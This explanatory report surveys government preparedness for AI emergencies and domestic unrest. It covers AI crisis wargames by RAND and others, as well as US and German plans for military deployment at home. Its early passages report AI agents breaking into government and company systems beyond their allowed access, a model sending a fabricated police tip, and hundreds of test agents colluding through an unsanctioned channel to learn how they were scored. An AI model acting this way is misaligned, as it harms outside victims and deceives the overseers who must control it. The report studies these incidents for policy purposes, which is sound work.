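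The case fits the cyber plan better than Grundy and Sadler's argument implies. An intruder got into a government system, and the framework assigns a minister and a department to such incidents. The plan didn't help because nobody activated it. Australian law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within hours of becoming aware of them, but victims can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The company whose agent broke in was in a better position to know, but it was on the other side of the world. A new category for AI would not have changed this, although a direct line to the AI companies, which Grundy and Sadler also proposed, might have.

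TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The article also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company did not detect for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. Evidence can also be lost during such delays, because many cloud services delete detailed logs after one to three months unless the customer has arranged to keep them.

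Reporting deadlines would shorten only part of the delay. A deadline of 72 hours or five days generally runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so it limits the time spent consulting lawyers but not the time before the company finds out. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, the whole delay came before the company knew. The monitoring and tamper-proof logging practices that NIST and its partners recommended would have helped more in that case than any notification law.

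The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was much larger. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The evaluator METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. A wide range of people would call that loss of control, at least for a time.

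Yet the break-in would have counted for little under most existing triggers. The American cyber scale measures consequences for public safety, national security and the economy, so a break-in at one company that hurt no one would probably rank near the bottom. California's SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Europe's reporting duty applies to models on the market, so a company might argue that it does not cover a model still being tested. The break-in was alarming because so many agents coordinated without permission, which a scale based on harm does not measure. The federal definition of a control incident can capture this because it is based on what the agents did rather than the harm they caused, but the agencies wrote it three months later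 and no plan yet uses it as a trigger.

The incidents did not test whether the American government could make a company or cloud provider switch off AI agents within an afternoon, which is the hardest part of a response. As far as is known, OpenAI was able to stop its own agents and had every reason to, so no official had to order a shutdown.

The incidents had many victims and tested how governments treat them. Mitiga's executive counts about 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and believes the true number is over 80. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so it has an interest in a high count, but the disclosed cases alone include the Medicare portal and forms at the US State Department. Under the ten federal practices, AI companies should notify the organizations their agents have harmed and share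 timelines with them. The practices include no advice for those organizations, as the executive complains, though hospitals, police forces and benefit agencies will mostly encounter such incidents as victims.

Arrangements for warning other countries are weaker still. The Super Intelligence Force calls for American companies to report promptly to the US government. An Australian minister would then find out only if the company or an American official chose to pass the report on, and neither government has published an arrangement that guarantees such notice.

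## What have crisis exercises about AI found?

Few governments have rehearsed an AI emergency, so most public evidence about how officials might handle one comes from research institutes. RAND has contributed the most. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners, and its researchers have published reports on some of them.

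### How a "Day After AGI" game works

Ten to 16 players sit as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and runs the meeting. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the players on an unfolding emergency and answers questions. The players assess what it means for national security, discuss options drafted by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. At the end the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working backward from the crisis to what the government could have done beforehand.

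The game takes two hours and requires no preparation. Players represent the interests of their assigned department without imitating any real secretary. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the judgments that decisions depended on, and for the capabilities and "playbooks" (ready-made plans for particular tasks) that players wished they had. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect Washington to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance, so they want to learn now what officials would need.

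Short games are easy to repeat with different people. According to Girven, one of the RAND researchers, the team had run 52 games on nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 players a game.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run's 12 players included one government staffer and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues report the four runs together, so it is hard to tell whether officials and analysts reacted differently.

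In the first turn, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, there were disruptions across the country, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. Players' options included shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states.

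All four groups argued about who was responsible, and especially whether China was involved, because almost every other decision depended on the answer. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before the system spread, but it could hardly ask for that help while mobilizing against China.

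Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because they feared further attacks, they leaned toward more aggressive steps, even disruptive ones.

Every group also wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how switching them off would affect the economy, or how to reach the companies that made them, some of which would be foreign. With nothing better to go on, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors.

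In the second turn, a week later, the players received confirmation that the attackers were AI agents under nobody's control. The agents had spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. The players now wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to understand the agents' goals, in case it was possible to talk to them.

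Two groups discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought the danger was great enough to call for something like civil defense, with citizens perhaps destroying machines that could be turned against them. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery, and might make the conflict worse. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that the other groups planned to use to coordinate the response.

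Afterward, the players' wishes fell into a few groups:

- **Analysis.** They wanted experts who could examine an unfamiliar AI model within days, trace its origin or owner, and judge whether an attack was deliberate. Many thought the government would have to borrow these people from AI companies.
- **Shutdown.** They wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and switching off compromised systems, with physical switches and manual backups where possible.
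- **Resilience.** They wanted secure communications and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.
- **Diplomacy.** They wanted a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before a crisis, and options for deterring any country that tried to exploit American weakness.
- **Rules.** They wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that lives mostly in computer networks, and agreed messages for the public.

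Players also said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write such a shutdown plan. Since some of them had held senior posts, this is some evidence that no secret plan exists. It isn't conclusive, because most officials never see most plans, and anyone who had seen a classified one could not have mentioned it in a RAND game.

Smith and colleagues present attribution, or working out who was responsible, as the central problem. That is partly because of the exercise's design, since players who are not told who attacked them will spend time trying to find out. The more informative finding is how much harm a wrong guess would do. A group that mobilized against China in the first turn would have spent a week antagonizing the country whose help it needed in the second.

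The real incidents of 2026 were far less dangerous than those in the exercises, and the difficulty arose earlier. Australian officials did not know that anyone had broken into the Medicare portal until OpenAI told them, so they did not have to debate who had done it. The first turn of a more realistic exercise might include no visible attack, only a late and incomplete message from a company.

### When China seems about to win

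*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise. In the first turn, intelligence agencies say China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

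Players had no reliable way to check either claim, although the company had an obvious interest in having its own believed. Players often favored more investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed mainly about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted to act fast, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures and making relations with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

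Players' estimates of how much time they had depended on what they meant by AGI, which is further evidence that "a rival achieves AGI" would be a poor trigger for a plan.

In Cyber Surprise, an exercise RAND ran six times in 2025, American intelligence discovers that China has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software flaws very quickly. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as the flaws are fixed. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it, and the attacker could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

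Many players wanted to escalate, according to the *Faster, Please!* newsletter's *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. They argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it".

This casts some doubt on the strategy of deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that rivals who understood the steps of escalation would take them carefully. These players were ready to escalate without knowing who had attacked them or how advanced the Chinese system was. However, real officials could well be more cautious, because players in a two-hour game don't have to live with the war that might follow.

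### Viruses and jobs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 players. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes their nature, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. A government would want these for natural epidemics anyway, so this recommendation depends less on the scenario than most.

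The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran its own exercise on AI and biology for senior figures from several countries at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. NTI (2025) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, lacks the capabilities and speed to deal with the problem. RAND's players were advising an American president, so they had less reason to focus on the treaty.

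RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario was about an economic crisis, and the other, RAND's business and civil society game, was set outside the cabinet room. The players included former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game they warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining, unemployment insurance or job programs could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to shrink while demand for public spending rose, and worried that a few AI companies might grow powerful enough to resist governments.

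Researchers concluded that Congress should authorize emergency spending in advance and have it start automatically when job losses pass a set threshold. The American automation commission's 1966 proposals had no such trigger. The players' fears about the speed of job losses are weaker evidence, because they were reacting to a disruption written into the scenario.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five exercises, interviews and a review of earlier research. It argues that companies using AI should each name an executive who is responsible for it and write procedures for people to override consequential systems. Large buyers, investors and insurers could reward developers that manage risks well, and unions, employers and local groups could prepare for workers losing their jobs. None of these steps requires a new law, but they depend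 on organizations paying for precautions that largely benefit others.

RAND has other scenarios, including one about foreign exploitation of unrest over AI, covered in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. RAND's publications also reuse games, so adding up their totals would exaggerate the evidence. The business and civil society scenario appears again, alongside Cyber Surprise, among the 26 games in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*. Some of the 17 games in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* are probably part of that set too.

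### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere began running a different kind of game, Intelligence Rising, years earlier. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, about 200 hours in total.

In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu. On each turn, a team picks two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its research effort on a chart of AI advances. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly from scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength and partly by rolling dice. The players' own choices produce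 the crisis, unlike in Robot Insurgency, where the second turn happens regardless of what players decided in the first.

Some patterns recurred across the games. Teams stole one another's AI models and research secrets so often that players who had done well for hours could suddenly lose their lead. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. When one side was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the side that was behind often took military action to stop it. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly to get control of computing chips.

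Good outcomes in the game almost always required rivals to cooperate, and often required a pause before anyone reached AGI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede may be less realistic. They made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, but later found the game's pace more accurate than their own forecasts.

The paper is unusually frank about the study's weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and wrote up the lessons. They worked mostly from memory, as only 17 of the 43 games had written records. Most players came from groups already interested in AI. All five conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk.

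The facilitators also noticed that players from the United States and Europe were less comfortable playing China, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. American players' portrayal of Xi Jinping therefore probably reflects their own expectations more than Chinese policy, which is a problem for any game in which the other side's behavior matters.

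### Exercises with governments in the room

CISA's June 2024 exercise is still the clearest case of a government rehearsing an AI incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts took part at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. An official said it dealt with "threats we are seeing now", so it did not cover systems more advanced than those of 2024. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, as is its normal practice, so outsiders cannot learn much from the result.

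In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day foresight workshop on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that participants came from government, universities and business, and that staff from the government's foresight unit led two of the discussion groups.

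European officials have taken part in exercises that come closer to simulating a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND's European branch developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company their government had publicly backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Ministers who had found a way to pressure FlowGPT's developer had nobody they could pressure over the new model.

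The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted thresholds agreed beforehand so that they could spend that time responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Because they had funded the company, acting against it would have meant admitting a mistake. American officials could face a similar difficulty, because the Pentagon and many civil agencies now depend on companies the government might have to restrain.

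The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, led an exercise with members of two US House committees on 21 July 2026. Lawmakers of both parties played the American side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese hacking operations played China, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Using an AI agent is one way to avoid the problem of Americans playing China, though its training data includes only hacking operations that someone discovered and documented.

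AI was a modest part of the scenario. Defense One (2026) describes a few AI-related attacks, such as interference with logistics systems, a misinformation campaign and a prompt injection, in which attackers trick an AI system into following their instructions. Lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or provoke it. The organizers sent reporters out so that the lawmakers could speak freely. This probably improved the discussion, but it limited what anyone else can learn from it.

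Companies are also rehearsing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. There appears to be no public record of any government testing its real procedures, with its own lawyers and duty officers, against a loss of control over AI.

### How much the exercises can establish

Games are good at revealing disagreements and missing knowledge. If a former deputy secretary cannot think who would have the power to switch off a fleet of robots, that is worth knowing even if the setting is artificial. Games are also cheap enough to repeat, and a gap that recurs with different players is less likely to be one group's oversight.

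Some of the findings follow from how the organizers set up the game. RAND's notetakers listen for capabilities and playbooks that players want, including ones the discussion only implies, so it would be surprising if a game ended without any. RAND's players also did not have to choose between priorities, whereas a secretary of defense who asks for a new analysis center in a real budget has to give up something else. The priorities the players named are informative about what worries them, but they are weak evidence about what the government should buy.

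The choice of participants also affects the results. RAND invited officials whose work touched on AI or national security, people they recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in the subject. Officials who consider AGI a distraction were less likely to attend a two-hour exercise about it. Participants in an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, first went through the institute's own research on AI risks. People who have just read about loss of control will probably take it more seriously than a cabinet that is already dealing with another crisis.

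No published AI exercise shows that groups with a plan do better than groups without one, or that people who have played respond better later. This is the largest gap in the evidence. Researchers could test whether a plan helps by giving a written playbook to half the groups, chosen at random, and having judges assess the decisions without knowing which groups had it. Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* mentions that researchers have called for more work on experimental design. Smith and colleagues plan to move in this direction with runs in which players can trace an attack quickly or criticize a ready-made playbook.

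In exercises on state cyberattacks without AI, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players on an imaginary Principals Committee also responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure who had attacked. The trouble RAND's players had identifying the attacker is therefore at least partly a problem with cyberattacks in general. AI adds the possibility that no government or criminal is behind the attack, and it makes mistaken retaliation against another country more likely.

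Crimson Contagion shows what a larger exercise can do. The departments that would respond in a real crisis took part, so they found specific gaps in their own budgets and legal powers. A two-hour role-play can't find such gaps because the players are imagining the powers of their offices, but it can suggest which powers a larger exercise should test.

### Findings that recur across organizers

Separate teams have reached some of the same conclusions, but the teams are less independent than they look. RAND's European games used the same method as its American ones. RAND's AGI center has received gifts from Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, and Intelligence Rising started with money from the Long Term Future Fund. All of these funders support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings, but a shared concern about these risks may well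 have influenced which scenarios the teams chose to write.

The best-supported finding is probably that governments depend on AI companies for information. It appeared in Two Moonshots, in the European officials' games and in Intelligence Rising, where states were always catching up with the previous generation of technology. Events in 2026 also support it, because governments learned of several incidents only when a company told them.

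Players in both Cyber Surprise and Intelligence Rising were tempted to strike a rival before it got too far ahead. The games had different designers, rules and players, so this similarity is less likely to be a coincidence. But both set up a race between the United States and China, so they may only show that people will race when told they are in a race. Players in both series also wanted to cooperate with rivals but found this hard to arrange once the crisis had started.

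Participants also repeatedly noticed that nobody had a plan. In the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise on 8 April 2025, teams played American agencies and foreign governments dealing with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then hints that China had reached AGI. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's report, quotes participant Peter Huang: "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Huang added that it seemed impossible to write one that covered every contingency.

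RAND's players wanted a detailed response plan anyway, while the European officials wanted smaller measures, such as agreed thresholds and a way to reach developers quickly. Huang's objection applies mainly to plans for a particular course of events. Officials can decide who declares an emergency and whom to call first without knowing how it will unfold.

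## What plans exist for unrest at home?

Governments have few plans for an AI crisis, but their armed forces have planned in detail for riots and rebellions for more than a century. The American plans are the best documented, partly because Army historians have written three volumes on the subject, ending with Scheips's *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1945–1992*.

### War Plan White

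The United States saw strikes, bombings and fear of revolution in 1919. That October, the head of Army intelligence warned the War Department's planners that American communists might revolt. The planners began drafting War Plan White that winter. In May 1920 Newton Baker, the secretary of war, authorized them to widen it to cover any uprising, whatever the rebels believed.

The planners distinguished minor emergencies from major ones. In a minor emergency, a state would ask for help with a local disturbance that the nearest troops could handle. In a major emergency, a series of disturbances would interfere with the mail, trade between states or the work of government, and the federal government would act directly. Each of the Army's nine regional commands wrote its own version of the plan. The planners also worked out how to bring food into the cities if rebels seized or sabotaged the railroads.

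The logistics were sensible, but the intelligence was very poor. One estimate counted millions of Americans as possible enemies because of their race or politics, including 322,284 "Red" radicals, 914,854 socialists and 2,475,371 "unorganized Negroes". Nobody knows where these numbers came from, and the regional officers had no way to check them.

The Army used parts of the plan in 1932, when an estimated 17,000 First World War veterans and their families came to Washington. They wanted early payment of a bonus that the government had promised in 1924 but deferred until 1945, according to the history magazine American Heritage. On 28 July, nearly 200 cavalrymen, 300 infantrymen and five tanks moved in to clear them out, according to the Army's official history, quoted in Blanchard (2025), *1932 — July 28, DC Police & US Army confront "Bonus Expeditionary Force"*.

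The troops cleared the veterans out by the next day, but some came back in 1933. This time President Roosevelt's administration gave them a campsite, meals and places in a public works program. Congress paid the bonus in 1936, which ended the dispute.

### Garden Plot

The Army wrote its next general plan, Garden Plot, after riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965 and in Newark and Detroit in 1967. It had good reason to want a plan, because in Detroit, National Guard soldiers with little riot training fired more than 150,000 rounds, while the Army's regular paratroopers fired about 200. But the drafters also listed "anti-draft" and "anti-Vietnam" elements among the likely sources of trouble, again mixing lawful political opposition with violence.

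The Pentagon activated Garden Plot for the Los Angeles riots of 1992, and the plan helped to get troops there. But their commander believed that soldiers could not do police work, although the president had invoked a law that allowed it. He turned down many requests of the kind the Guard had accepted a day earlier. Police officers approaching a house also called out "cover me" to the marines with them, meaning that they should aim and be ready. The marines fired about 200 rounds into the house but hit nobody. A joint exercise would probably have exposed both misunderstandings.

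After the attacks of September 2001, the new Northern Command, which defends North America, replaced Garden Plot with a concept plan for "civil disturbance operations". An Army handbook for 2011–2012 called it CONPLAN 2502, but other military documents use 3502. It is unclear which number is current, or how much the plan has changed since.

### Who may send soldiers, and when

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress passed it after Reconstruction, during which federal troops had protected the rights of freed slaves in the South. Soldiers can still fly in supplies or lend equipment to the police.

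The Insurrection Act, a group of laws from 1792 to 1871, is the main exception. WSOC-TV's *What is the Insurrection Act?* (2026) reproduces its text, which lets a president send troops in three situations:

1. A state faces an insurrection, and its legislature or governor asks for help.
2. The president considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
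3. Violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law.

Only the first of the Insurrection Act's three main provisions for deploying troops requires the state's consent. Whichever provision applies, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the people involved to go home. *The Insurrection Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2022) calls the law vague but "not a blank check". Its practical limits come largely from custom. Brookings' *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 briefing in which lawyers told congressional staff that these limits trace back to a Justice Department opinion of the 1960s. Under that opinion's reading, a president should use the Act only in narrow cases, such as when an overwhelmed state asks for help or someone defies a court order. One of the lawyers suggested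 that Congress write this reading into law.

The National Guard complicates matters because governors and presidents can both command it. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* (2025) explains its three legal positions:

| Status | Who commands? | Who pays? | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | The governor | The state | No |
| Title 32 | The governor | The federal government | Generally not |
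| Title 10 ("federalized") | The president | The federal government | Yes, unless an exception such as the Insurrection Act applies |

Washington, D.C., has no governor, so the president always commands its Guard.

In 2025 President Trump federalized about 4,000 California Guard soldiers during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, and later 300 in Illinois, without invoking the Insurrection Act. In Illinois he relied on a law that applies when a president is "unable with the regular forces" to carry out federal law. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a Supreme Court majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. Because the military is rarely allowed to enforce the law, a president would probably need some other authority, such as the Insurrection Act, before using this law to federalize the Guard.

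Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about future emergencies. He imagined a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular troops too far away. Under the majority's reasoning, the president presumably could not use this law to call up the Guard. Kavanaugh also thought presidents might respond to the ruling by sending regular soldiers more often.

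In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the California takeover was unlawful too. The majority held that the protests fell far short of a rebellion, which it defined as a violent, armed, organized and open uprising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the court should not have ruled because the government wanted to drop its appeal, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

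Neither court settled how far judges should defer to a president who invokes the Insurrection Act itself. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that judges cannot decide this without studying the history of the law. In January 2026, Trump threatened to use the act in Minnesota. No president had invoked it since 1992. The Pentagon readied about 1,500 active-duty troops, which the White House called routine contingency planning, according to The Media Line's *Minnesota Governor Deploys National Guard After Trump Threatens Insurrection Act*. Henry Stimson defended Rainbow Five in much the same way in 1941, but that defense is less reassuring when the president has just threatened to carry out the plan.

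### New plans and forces since 2025

Northern Command (NORTHCOM, 2025) announced that its commander had sent the secretary of defense a Level 3 concept plan on 20 March 2025, under an order from Trump about protecting the country's "territorial integrity". The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian research group, has sued for military records on detention, crowd control and the use of force in civil unrest. In July 2026 the government released slides to Cato from a secret two-day wargame held in February 2025 for a plan called CONPLAN 3900. In the slides, planners listed a "limited suspension of Posse Comitatus" as an option and raised the question of invoking the Insurrection Act. One phase covered most of the southwestern United States, far beyond the border.

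The Cato Institute regards this plan as the blueprint for the deployments that followed. The timing is consistent with that view, and some of the measures in the wargame were soon used. But planners are supposed to list options, including bad ones, and outsiders do not know which options Pete Hegseth approved.

The National Guard's new arrangements are much better documented. In August 2025 Trump ordered every state's Guard to be ready to help put down civil disturbances. Under the National Guard Bureau's *National Guard Response Force Implementation* (2025), each state and territory had until 1 April 2026 to form a unit of up to 500 soldiers. A quarter of each unit must be able to deploy within eight hours and the whole unit within 24. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon readies National Guard ‘reaction force’ to respond to protests* put the expected total at 23,500 soldiers. Washington also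 has a permanent public-order brigade, in operation since March 2026.

### Germany's stricter rules

Germany tightly restricts the use of its army at home. A constitutional amendment of 1968 allows the federal government to use soldiers against organized, armed insurgents, but only if the police cannot cope and the insurgents threaten the existence of the state or its democratic order. Either chamber of parliament can order the soldiers to stop. No government has ever deployed soldiers against insurgents under this amendment. In 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled that dangers from a demonstrating crowd do not justify using the army under the constitution's disaster powers.

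Germany relies on police rather than soldiers to control unrest. Each state maintains riot police and lends them to the others, so about 31,000 officers were available for the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017. They still failed to prevent several nights of rioting and looting. But if a chancellor did send troops onto the streets, parliament could order them withdrawn, a quick veto that American law doesn't give Congress.

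### Order, troops and logistics

Nearly all these plans deal with restoring order. Planners decide which units go, how fast, by what route and with what equipment, who commands them, and when they may use force. The training list for the Guard's new units includes crowd management, de-escalation, radio use, formations, batons, shields, Tasers and pepper spray, but nothing on why the crowd has gathered or who might negotiate with it.

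This is partly right, since most people would be alarmed if an army had its own policy on wages or housing. But civilian officials rarely have a matching plan that names who will meet the protesters, what that person may offer, and how soon. Nottingham's magistrates had to improvise during the Luddite attacks. German police have a legal duty to cooperate with the organizers of demonstrations, which the Constitutional Court set out in 1985 in a case about a protest against a nuclear power plant. This duty is a modest step, because the police can negotiate over a march but not over the power plant.

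In 1967, in the last days of the Detroit riot, President Johnson appointed a commission under Illinois governor Otto Kerner to study the causes of the unrest. In early 1968 it blamed segregation, unemployment, police conduct and white racism, and proposed large jobs and housing programs. Johnson mostly set these proposals aside. The government had already acted within weeks on the commission's early advice to give the National Guard more riot training. Giving soldiers another week of training is much easier than rebuilding part of a city, and officials can check that they have done it.

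### The Minerva program

The Pentagon paid for research into the causes of unrest, mostly abroad. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, started the Minerva program in 2008 to fund university social scientists, initially with about $50 million over five years. Gates thought officials had gone into Iraq and Afghanistan knowing too little about either society. Some anthropologists objected that military money would distort their field, so the National Science Foundation ran part of the selection process.

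Minerva's researchers studied subjects such as extremism, Chinese politics and how protest movements spread. One project looked for tipping points in events such as Egypt's 2011 revolution and Turkey's 2013 protests. In 2014 *The Guardian* published an article suggesting that the Pentagon was preparing for mass civil breakdown at home. That went beyond the evidence, though such research could help a government stop protests as well as understand them.

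In March 2025, the Pentagon ordered the closure of its Office of Net Assessment. It also ended its Minerva research program that month, as part of a cut of 91 social science studies that it expected would save more than $30 million in the first year. By the end of the year, it was spending less on research into why people rebel and more on soldiers trained to respond to unrest.

### Rex 84 and public alarm

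Readiness Exercise 1984, or Rex 84, brought together 34 federal agencies. In one part, officials practiced detaining very large numbers of undocumented Central American migrants and, by later accounts, about 4,000 American citizens whom the attorney general had labeled security threats. FEMA would have run the detention camps on military bases.

The *Miami Herald* published the details in July 1987, during the congressional hearings on the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. At the hearings, Representative Jack Brooks asked Oliver North, a White House aide, about reports of a plan to suspend the Constitution. The committee's chairman cut off the question because it touched on secret matters, and this probably caused more suspicion than most answers would have.

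Rex 84 was an exercise, and nobody has shown that officials intended to carry it out. But the fear had some basis, because the government had interned about 120,000 Japanese Americans in the 1940s and the FBI had kept lists of people to arrest in an emergency. Attorney General William French Smith also objected in 1984 that FEMA was exceeding its proper role.

The secrecy did lasting harm. Rex 84 gave rise to a conspiracy theory that FEMA runs hidden prison camps, which has made some Americans distrust the agency that is supposed to help them after hurricanes. In 2015 the governor of Texas ordered the State Guard to monitor an ordinary Army exercise, Jade Helm 15, because of rumors that it was a cover for martial law.

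The Guard's reaction force also became public through a leak, when The Washington Post published *Pentagon plan would create military ‘reaction force’ for civil unrest* (2025). Kori Schake, a defense scholar at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, warned that the administration was making it easier to use Guard troops against the wishes of governors. Schake is not a habitual critic of the military, so officials would be unwise to dismiss her warning as partisan.

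### Freier's "Known Unknowns"

Nathan Freier, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who had worked on the Pentagon's 2005 defense strategy, made the best-known argument for thinking about domestic upheaval more broadly. *Known Unknowns* (Freier, 2008), published by the US Army War College, defines a strategic shock as an event that planners have neglected so badly that it forces the Pentagon to change its strategy, spending and missions. The attacks of September 2001 were a shock by this definition, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was only a surprise, because the military had prepared for wars of that kind.

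Freier argued that the attacks caught the Pentagon unprepared because officials had thought about ordinary terrorism, which they considered a nuisance, and nuclear terrorism, which they considered a catastrophe, but had neglected everything in between. He expected that the next shock would probably also come from such a gap, and perhaps from what he called threats of context, which are dangers that no enemy intends, such as epidemics or the collapse of a state.

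One of the paper's three examples was "violent, strategic dislocation inside the United States". Freier listed possible causes, including economic collapse, insurgency, epidemics and the loss of a working legal order. The military might then have to abandon many commitments abroad. Civilian leaders would have to decide quickly when soldiers could use force against Americans, and later how to hand control back to the police. Freier did not expect this soon but wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to give it some attention.

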